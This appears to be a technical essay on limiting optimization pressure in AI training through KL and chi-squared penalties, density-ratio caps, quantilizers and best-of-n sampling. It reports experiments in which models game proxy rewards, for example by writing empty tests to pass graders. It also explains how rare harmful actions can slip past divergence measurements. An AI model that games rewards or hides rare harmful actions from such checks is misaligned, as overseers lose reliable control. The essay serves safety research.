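The change in the teacher's behavior was no milder in longer episodes. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL divergence available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. This experiment is a good argument for their recommendation that developers consider total KL divergence instead of KL divergence per token.

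The experiment only partly tests the theorem. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward, as it does for the programs in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified that part of the argument. No unprecedented event triggered the silence, and nobody measured the agent's divergence from real teachers. The evidence also comes from one base model, one crude reward and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They did establish that an agent can steer an imitator into a repetitive pattern with a small initial KL divergence and then stay there with almost no further divergence.

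### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the imitator with one that underestimates the probability of every action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator. It keeps a set of the models of the demonstrator that it rates most plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

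Suppose two models of the engineers remain plausible. The first assigns probability 0.90 to repairing the code, 0.09 to asking the user and 0.01 to deleting the test. The second assigns 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The cautious imitator repairs the code with probability 0.80, asks the user with probability 0.09, never deletes the test, and passes the decision to an engineer with the remaining probability of 0.11.

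If the true description of the engineers is in the set, no action is ever more likely under the imitator than under the engineers. The second cap is then 1. Any agent within some KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the engineers themselves, and a quantilizer built on it has its full guarantee relative to them, provided it passes a decision on when the imitator leaves it too little probability to work with. An action that the engineers would never take is impossible for both kinds of agent, even after an unprecedented event. (A KL limit would still allow very large increases in things the engineers do once in a billion tasks.)

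A parameter α controls how unlikely a model can become before the imitator drops it from the set. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true model, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if that prior is one in a million and the tolerated failure rate δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The developer doesn't know the true model's prior and has to estimate it, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the true model isn't among the candidates.

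A smaller α makes the imitator ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value. The probability therefore tends to zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. In a toy example, it started with about half a million candidate models and learned to choose restaurants for three picky clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, which was about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left.

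Language would be much harder. If the plausible models leave even 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator has a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-token response without asking. If the models agree on nothing, it can't act at all. The method also has no practical implementation, because keeping track of all the plausible models is intractable. A group of separately trained networks might approximate them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

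Staying close to what trusted people would do also limits what an agent can achieve. According to one reply to Cohen and colleagues on LessWrong, the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person can recognize a cure for malaria and reward it without knowing how to produce one, so rewards may extend further beyond familiar cases than imitation does. According to another reply, imitation may not be fundamentally more limited, since rewards can't always be extrapolated either. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". That limit seems acceptable where a single bad action could be disastrous, but harder to justify for a task like mathematics, where a wrong attempt does no harm and a computer can check the answer.

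## Training and sampling methods that limit the density ratio

Developers can limit the density ratio during training by adding a penalty that grows faster than KL divergence as the ratio gets large. They can also limit it when the system acts, by having the system choose only among actions freshly sampled from the base policy. Researchers have tried both methods on tasks whose proxy rewards they knew to be faulty.

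### Quantilizers trained on demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks. In a version of Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at every step. In a version of Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, but the designer also wants the agent not to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and keeps scoring.

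Carey used 901 human demonstrations of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. For comparison, Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and an optimizer on the proxy reward by reinforcement learning.

All three optimizers gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers on every task, but they clearly beat the imitator only on Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. On Mountain Car and pinball they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true when the baseline is the optimizer but mostly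 not when it is the imitator.

The results also don't match the theory. Carey's guarantee applies only to pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there can only be a penalty, but the quantilizers did best on Hopper. One likely reason is that the pinball quantilizers had little to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The Hopper result doesn't test the guarantee, because the trained robot could take actions that have no ratio cap. Each demonstrated movement pushed a joint one way, the other way or not at all, but the robot used the network's *average* prediction for each joint, so it could make fractional movements that nobody had demonstrated. The experiment is better evidence that imitating the best demonstrations can work than that a cap makes it safe.

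### Penalizing visited states

The main alternative to the KL penalty in training is a chi-squared penalty, because limiting chi-squared divergence limits any harm with finite variance. Laidlaw and colleagues base their version on a definition of a reasonable proxy reward. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy never visits.

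Their traffic simulation shows how such a proxy fails. Average speed is a correlated proxy because it goes with short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed stops a car on the on-ramp for good, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind it on the ramp wait forever. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the new policy gets less true reward than the base policy.

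Their Theorem 5.1 limits how badly this can go. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit, with later visits counting for less. For any policy that never goes where the base policy never goes,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. This difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the mean of the difference by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). That increase equals the proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

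If the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. With a correlation of 0.5, the same proxy gain guarantees a true gain of only 0.07. For the coding agent that wipes the customer records once in a thousand tasks, χ² is about 1,000. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the theorem then guarantees no true improvement until the proxy rises by 19 standard deviations.

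Based on the theorem, a developer can train on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², using a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher. The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so a policy that maximizes this objective is at least as good as the base policy in true reward, though it may not be better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks on which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. The developer also has to know the correlation, which requires measuring true reward on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

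The theorem concerns the states a policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the policies' choices of action. This difference matters when a system runs for a long time. For example, a machine might have a 1% chance of breaking permanently at each step under the base policy and a 2% chance under a new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only 0.004 nats per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time that the machine spends broken rises from about a half to two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on an f-divergence between action choices, at any scale, can guarantee against reward hacking.

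The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that writes one response to one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where chance events and other people also affect what happens next.

Penalizing visited states is harder because nobody can calculate how often a policy will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the new policy's states from the base policy's and used its output as an estimate of the log density ratio. They compared the methods on a small grid world and four realistic tasks, including the traffic task. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules in a simulation, and the proxy ignores political costs. In the insulin task, the policy treats simulated diabetic patients, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and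 a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

| Median true reward (higher is better) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
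| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Switching the penalty from actions to visited states made more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. On the glucose task, penalizing actions left the patients no better off than under the base policy, while penalizing visited states achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave. On the pandemic task, even the best result, −10.24 with a KL penalty on visited states alone, achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The base policy there imitated strategies that governments had used and some written by hand, and a policy that has to stay close to those can't get much better.

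These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the experimenters found by looking at the true reward. A developer can't do that, so how well a penalty works when its strength is slightly wrong matters more. Chi-squared has a clear advantage in this respect. On the language-model task, it beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tested, while KL did so at two. At the best strength for each, all five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons with the base model, which is a small improvement, and one of the five KL runs won only 12%.

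Laidlaw and colleagues' implementation weakens the protection against rare actions. Chi-squared estimates depend heavily on a few very large ratios, which made training unstable, so they limited the penalty on any one state and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². If an agent wipes the records once in a thousand tasks, nearly all of its χ² of 1,000 comes from 0.1% of its actions, so trimming could remove the evidence of the wiping.

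### A chi-squared version of preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Under the exponential formula for a KL-penalized policy, β × ln(ratio), where the ratio is the density ratio, equals the reward plus a constant. DPO therefore treats β × ln(ratio) as the model's implied reward and adjusts the model until the responses people preferred have the higher implied rewards. Huang and colleagues replace ln(ratio) with ratio + ln(ratio), a one-line change, and call the result χPO. Its target policy maximizes reward under a combined chi-squared and KL penalty.

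If rewards differ by at most R, the ideal χPO policy's density ratio is at most 1 + R/β. Probabilities add up to 1, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its ratio + ln(ratio) is also at most 1. For every other response, ratio + ln(ratio) is therefore at most 1 + R/β. The logarithm of a ratio above 1 is positive, so the ratio itself can't exceed that bound either. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 21, whereas a KL penalty would allow a ratio of 485 million.

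The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so a fairer comparison holds the KL divergence equal. The figures here assume normally distributed rewards and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, as in the earlier comparison with a quantilizer. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the density ratio is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly with reward. It reaches about 740 at a reward of 6, compared with 810,000 under a KL penalty. If actions that score above 6 each do $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is about $760 per decision instead of $1.5 million. The mean proxy reward falls only slightly, from 3.03 to 2.83. However, if the reward has no maximum, the ratio still has no cap.

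Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any other policy, given enough data. With *n* human comparisons, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the other policy's is, with high probability, at most a constant times

V × e^(2R) × √(C × ln(number of candidate models) / n).

V is the largest difference between two implied rewards. C is the average density ratio over the other policy's actions, which equals 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. For a quantilizer whose cut-off falls between two actions, C is 1/q. Matching a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks actions by *true* reward therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the base policy.

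The guarantee holds only if the compared responses come from the base policy, the candidate models include the ideal χPO policy, and β suits C, which the developer doesn't know. People's choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If preferences can take any form, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a guarantee of this kind, however many comparisons it gets. Because of the factor e^(2R), going from R = 1 to R = 5 also multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least nine million. So the theorem is useful for comparing algorithms, but nobody could use it to certify a particular model.

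An example from the χPO paper shows why the cap helps when data are scarce. Half the time, the base policy gives an answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have a probability of 0.00005 each. Everything else is worth 0. With 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner must then guess which one is good. If it guesses wrong and β is 0.01, a KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer almost every time. χPO has a ratio cap of 101, so it gives that answer at most 0.5% of the time.

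Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, though its own win rate still fell to 48% after four epochs at the higher β. Part of the gap at β = 0.005 comes from the difference in strength between the two penalties.

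### Safer ways to choose among n draws

Best-of-n sampling caps the density ratio at n, whatever rule the developer uses to choose among the n draws. The developer can therefore use a more careful rule than choosing the highest-scoring draw and keep the same cap.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Because the network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it has seen, they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score before choosing a response. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 draws per question.

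| Accuracy at n = 512 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the adjustment | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Adjustment only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% for a smaller n, so drawing more samples lowered it. The adjustment mostly prevented this drop. On the two tasks that the small network had not trained on, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best (last row of the table). Much of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from relying less on an inaccurate reward score.

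Adding random noise to the scores has a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) does this to protect the privacy of the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the method selects one of the n responses at random, with weights that grow exponentially with score. Others call this soft best-of-n. As n grows, the result approaches the KL-penalized policy, with the scale of the noise in place of β. The density ratio never exceeds n, but when n is large it can be very large on rare high-scoring responses, as it can under the KL penalty. If scores have a limited range, the noise can lower the cap below n. With scores between 0 and 5, a noise scale of 1 and n = 512, no response can become more than about 115 times as likely.

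*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduced a rejection sampler with a chi-squared penalty, and Jain and colleagues also add noise to this sampler for privacy. The sampler accepts a draw with a probability that rises linearly with the score above a threshold. If it rejects all n draws, it returns one more draw from the base policy, so the density ratio is at most n + 1. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, plain best-of-n got worse beyond some n, but neither noisy method did.

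Jain and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, every method of sampling and scoring falls short of a better policy's true reward by at least ¼ × √C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model). If the better policy is as selective as a 0.01-quantilizer, C is 100 and the shortfall is at least 2.5 times that error. Yu and colleagues find chi-squared methods too conservative, because they penalize all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

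Another approach, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging, keeps the selection rule but tunes how strongly it selects for proxy reward. Their algorithm uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards to find the n at which best-of-n's true reward peaks. It can also tune the amount of noise in soft best-of-n, or the average number of draws in their Poisson variant. In the Poisson variant, the density ratio is capped at this average, because an action can't be chosen more often than it is drawn.

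The search relies on a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n rises. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold in every such case. Suppose the good responses are those that the proxy ranks in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, together with those in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n then picks a good response about 95% of the time at n = 46, 10% at n = 10,000 and nearly always at n = 1,000,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy's rank rises. That is often plausible, but a developer who has found one peak should be careful about assuming it is the only one.

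| Method | Ratio cap |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n with lower scores for unusual responses | n |
| Soft best-of-n, or Gumbel noise | n, or less if scores have a limited range |
| Poisson number of draws | average number of draws |
| Chi-squared rejection sampling with n draws | n + 1 |
| χPO, if training reaches its ideal policy | 1 + R/β |
| KL penalty, if training reaches its ideal policy | exp(R/β) |

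The sampling methods are safer for a developer who needs a cap on the density ratio, because their caps hold by construction and don't depend on how well training went. They use more computing power, generating up to 512 responses for every one used. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses avoids this extra computation, but the trained model loses the guarantee, as Carey's networks did.

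### Clipped rewards

Clipping replaces every reward above a maximum with that maximum, and often every reward below a minimum with that minimum. It directly addresses the failure that heavy-tailed rewards cause under a KL limit. In the earlier example, earning more than a million once in 10,000 attempts raised the mean reward by about 200. With rewards clipped at 100, the same exploit would add only 0.01. Clipping also caps the density ratio of a KL-penalized policy, as any bounded reward does.

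Kwa and colleagues objected that a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the gains and losses that matter most. Suppose the reward is daily profit, clipped to between -$1,000 and $1,000. A strategy that makes $1,000 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $10 million on the remaining day has an average clipped reward of $998 per day, but it actually loses an average of $9,001 per day. The agent would choose this strategy over one that makes $900 every day.

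Clipping only the gains avoids this, because the risky strategy's average would then be accurate. It also blocks the exploit in the example, which depends on extremely high scores. The agent would miss some genuine windfalls, but its owner can probably accept that.

### Why clipping in PPO is not a ratio cap

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. It contains a limit on probability ratios that is easy to mistake for a safety cap. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of samples, and the algorithm takes several training steps on them. For each action it tracks the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its probability at the start of the round. If the action turned out better than expected by an amount A, its contribution to the objective is

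min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρ kept within that range, and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, raising it further earns nothing.

Clipping removes the incentive to raise the ratio above 1.2, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from going higher. All actions share the same parameters in a neural network, so training on other actions can easily push the ratio past 1.2, and nothing then pulls it back. Each round also measures the ratio against the latest policy instead of the base policy. An action that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each round is about a million times as likely after 76 rounds, so its probability can go from one in a billion to one in a thousand without the ratio exceeding 1.2 in any round.

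The experiments above show that this gives little protection. Carey's Hopper optimizer used PPO and learned to fall over. Laidlaw and colleagues also used PPO to train their policies with no penalty, including the one that blocked the on-ramp and the one that made the patients' true reward eight times worse.

Some systems enforce a stricter limit by discarding any token whose ratio is too far from 1, as GLM-5's training does with its factor-of-two limit. Such a mask restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. It discards a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00025, a change of only 0.015 percentage points, but keeps one whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99, a change of 49 points. The mask can therefore remove much of what the model could learn from unlikely tokens, including good ideas it rarely produces, while allowing the changes that alter its behaviour most.

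A limit on the absolute change in probability would be better for learning but worse for safety because, like a total-variation limit, it would allow a rare action to become many times more likely. To prevent this, a cap on the density ratio must tightly limit how much the probability of a rare action can increase, even though in mathematics an unlikely step may be the one that solves the problem.

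## What a measured divergence shows about how hard a policy optimizes

Trainers can log an estimate of KL divergence throughout training, but they have no comparable way to track the largest density ratio. A small measured KL divergence is not enough on its own to show that the policy has stayed close to the base policy. It takes further evidence or assumptions to conclude from closeness that the policy can do little extra harm, and more again to conclude from limited harm that it is optimizing mildly.

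| Step | Why it can fail | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| From a small measured KL divergence to a policy close to the base policy | The sample may miss the actions or the prompts on which the two differ most | Many more draws from realistic tasks, and a search for large ratios |
| From a close policy to little extra harm | KL divergence measures closeness on average and doesn't limit the largest ratio | A ratio cap, and a base policy that does little harm |
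| From little extra harm to mild optimization | A limit on probabilities holds whatever the policy is pursuing | Evidence about how the policy behaves in new situations |

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the base policy and still cause much more harm. Capping the ratio of the two policies' probabilities fixes this step of the argument, but even with a cap, the policy may not optimize mildly. There is still evidence for the argument.

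### Evidence that small changes keep behaviour ordinary

In a well-known thought experiment, a machine grants wishes literally. When its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, it gets her out by blowing the building up. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions like this, and language models seem to do so less. One explanation, from an online forum, is that modern training keeps each change to the policy small and shifts probability among actions the model has already tried. A model that has learned to carry people out through the front door therefore won't start causing explosions unless it has tried something similar and been rewarded for it.

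PPO's clipping is meant to keep each update small, but small updates can add up to a very large change over a whole run. The protection therefore comes from how training searches, since it can't directly reward an action it never samples. A one-in-a-billion action is unlikely to appear in ten million samples, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader that the model could satisfy by writing its own empty test function. Without a KL penalty, the trained model gave a wrong solution and cheated the grader in about 50% of its responses, while with a penalty of 0.05 it never did. The penalty also removed much of the benefit of training. Accuracy was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after training without a penalty and 40.7% after training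 with one, though the results varied by several points between runs.

The exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy implies that a penalty of 0.05 shouldn't be enough to outweigh the reward from this exploit. If passing earns a reward of 1, the best policy's odds of giving a passing response are e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the base policy's. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the best policy would then cheat almost every time, even if the base policy cheated only once in a million attempts. So the penalty probably worked by keeping the model from finding the exploit. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar about their method, which trains the model under one prompt but penalizes KL divergence only under its default prompt. That method held cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, with an accuracy of 44.2% under the training prompt.

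The best evidence that a measured KL divergence predicts anything is about forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old abilities. KL divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. In language-model experiments, it explained 71%.

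These reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the runs' small divergences to the model learning from its own samples. They prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under idealized conditions, such training ends at the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy among those that always pass. If the model can represent every policy, the result is the base policy restricted to passing responses, so an ideal training run would produce a quantilizer. Its ratio cap would be reassuring on tasks the base policy often passes, but not on those it almost never passes.

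Forgetting also differs from causing new kinds of harm. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base, policy), which rises when the policy loses existing behaviour but barely changes when it gains new behaviour. Forgetting scores are averages over ordinary benchmark questions, so an agent that wipes customer records once in a thousand tasks could keep its score on every benchmark.

Other experiments found a looser relation between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. One Llama model moved 71 nats from its starting point while learning an arithmetic game and forgot nothing. A Qwen model that moved only 3 nats while learning general-knowledge questions lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. A divergence in nats therefore means little unless the task is known. *RL Forgets!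 Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that limiting KL divergence on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. A developer who measures the divergence on coding tasks may learn little about how the model now answers medical questions.

### Wording and plans

Another objection is that KL divergence constrains a model's style more than its plans, because a plan can depend on very few tokens. Suppose one word early in the response determines whether the coding agent repairs the code or cheats, and the base policy chooses to cheat 1% of the time. An agent that always cheats but otherwise follows the base policy has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An agent that cheats no more often than the base policy but writes in a slightly different, harmless style, at 0.05 nats per token, reaches 25 nats after 500 tokens, which is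 more than five times as much.

In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that open models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat on programming tasks, while their written reasoning stayed closer to the reference model's. The models' instructions described the exploits and asked them not to use them, so the base policy was probably much more likely to cheat than the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This may be why a KL penalty prevented cheating in that earlier experiment but not in this one.

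A policy can also exploit its reward with no divergence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of leading models in simple grid worlds where the visible reward leaves out a safety goal. Without training on these tasks, the models systematically earned high rewards while doing poorly on the hidden goal. Each model was its own base policy, so its KL divergence was zero. A small divergence from such a model shows at most that further training has added little optimization, on average, to what the model already does.

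### What a sample can show

KL divergence is hard to measure when much of it comes from rare actions. The agent that wipes the customer records does so once in a thousand tasks, while its base policy does so once in a billion. A batch of 300 responses contains no such action 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). In a batch without it, every response is slightly less likely under the agent's policy than under the base policy, so the average log ratio is −0.001 nats, while the true KL divergence is 0.0128. Another common estimator averages ln r − 1 + 1/r, where r is the density ratio. It can't be negative, but here it gives 0.0000005. If a batch includes the action once, the average log ratio jumps to 0.045. Estimating this KL divergence with a standard error of 10% would take more than 100,000 responses.

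No number of samples is enough to bound the largest ratio. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves this for a tester who sees only an algorithm's outputs and wants to verify pure differential privacy, which is a limit on max-divergence. However many outputs the tester examines, an event too rare to appear among them could break the limit. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate the limit from samples without assumptions about the distributions.

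A sample can, however, support a ratio cap with exceptions. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 responses from the policy, looks up the probability of each under both models, and finds no ratio above r. If the policy gave actions with larger ratios a total probability of more than 0.001, the chance of seeing none of them would be below 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the policy has a ratio cap of r with exceptions of at most about 0.001. In general, bounding the exceptions at δ with this confidence takes about 3/δ draws. Gilbert and McMillan's tester, who can't look up probabilities, needs on the order of 1/δ² draws or more, which is a million when δ is 0.001.

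This test works for common problems but is weak against catastrophes. If a single action can do $1 billion of damage, it would take about 3 billion draws to bound the expected cost of the exceptions at $1 per task. An agent that wiped the records once in 100,000 tasks would have a 97% chance of getting through a test of 3,000 draws without wiping them. The draws must also come from the conditions the agent will meet in use, so the test can't cover an agent that changes its behaviour after an event that has never happened before.

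A developer with full access to both models can do better than sampling, because they can compare the probabilities of every possible next token at each position in a response. Suppose one token would start the command that wipes the records, and its probability has risen from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The developer would see a ratio of a million even if the agent picked another token. But the same rise could be spread over 20 tokens, each twice as likely as before. The developer would then see a ratio of only 2 at the first of these tokens, and would have to continue along that unlikely sequence to find the rest.

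### Reweighting samples from the base policy

Testing a new policy by running it can be dangerous. Importance sampling instead draws actions from the base policy and multiplies each action's cost by its density ratio. The average of these products estimates the new policy's expected cost.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that importance sampling takes about e^KL samples, provided that the log ratio is usually close to its average over the new policy's actions. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, that is about 22,000 samples. For the agent that wipes the records, e^KL is 1.01, but one sample is not nearly enough, because the base policy wipes the records only once in a billion tasks and the estimated damage is zero until a sample includes that action.

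This example is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't meet the theorem's proviso. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that Chatterjee and Diaconis's abstract mentions only the e^KL threshold, but their theorems are more precise. Their bound on the error includes a term for the probability that the log ratio is well above its average, which is 0.001 for this agent. With a hundred million samples, the theorem bounds the error in the estimated probability of wiping the records at about 0.002, twice the probability itself. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains more generally that averaging the logarithms of the ratios reduces the influence of rare, large ratios.

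A separate theorem for rare events uses the KL divergence of the policy *given that the event happens*. For wiping the records, this divergence is ln(10⁹), which gives the correct figure of about a billion samples. However, a developer can apply the theorem only to an event they have already thought of.

Common checks can also miss the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance is not a reliable sign of accuracy. They propose checking instead that no single ratio makes up much of the total, then give an example in which that check fails too. The base policy chooses uniformly among N actions. The new policy takes one of them about half the time and each of the others half as often as before. If N is a billion, a sample of 1,000 actions from the base policy almost certainly contains only ratios of 0.5. Each is 0.1% of the total, so the estimate passes the check.

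That sample still contains a warning, because density ratios must average 1 under the base policy. Here they average 0.5, so half of the new policy's probability must lie on actions that the sample missed. The same calculation would give 0.999 for the agent that wipes the records. With a real language model, the ratios of ordinary responses vary too much to reveal a gap of 0.001. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of density ratios over sequences, explain that if the steps are independent, the average squared ratio for a sequence is the product of the averages for its steps. An average of 1.01 per token becomes about 145 over 500 tokens, and detecting a gap of 0.001 would then take more than 100 million responses.

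### How many bits of choice a cap allows

Suppose a developer knows that a policy is a quantilizer and therefore has a true ratio cap. Critics object that a quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of choice, so it can still optimize very strongly if q is small enough.

Suppose an optimizer always finds the best plan it can describe in n bits, and the base policy generates plans from random bits, so that it picks any particular n-bit plan with probability at least about 2⁻ⁿ. The optimizer's plan then makes up at least that fraction of the base policy's probability, so every plan in the top 2⁻ⁿ must score at least as well. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the optimizer.

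If we fix a list of random draws from the base policy, the first 2ⁿ draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction. For the first 2ⁿ⁺³ draws, the chance is over 99.9%. An optimizer can identify the best of those 2ⁿ⁺³ draws by its position in the list, which takes n + 3 bits.

| q | Bits of choice | Largest multiple of the base policy's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
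| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 1 billion |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 997 | 10³⁰⁰ |

At q = 10⁻³⁰⁰, the quantilizer can select a plan that takes about 125 characters to describe, which might be enough for a short program that searches for the best way to reach a goal. This policy has a ratio cap but isn't mild, which is a good objection to treating every quantilizer as mild. It doesn't contradict the guarantee, because at this q the guarantee allows harm to rise by a factor of 10³⁰⁰, which is too weak a bound to be useful.

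At q = 0.01, the quantilizer selects too weakly to specify a complicated plan itself, so any planning has to come from the base policy. Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that samples from the top quarter of their attempts always makes coffee, with only 2 bits of selection. If the base policy were random motor movements instead, only an extremely small q would produce any coffee. The bits measure only the selection that the quantilizer adds, not the optimization that went into the base policy, which is considerable if the base policy is a capable language model.

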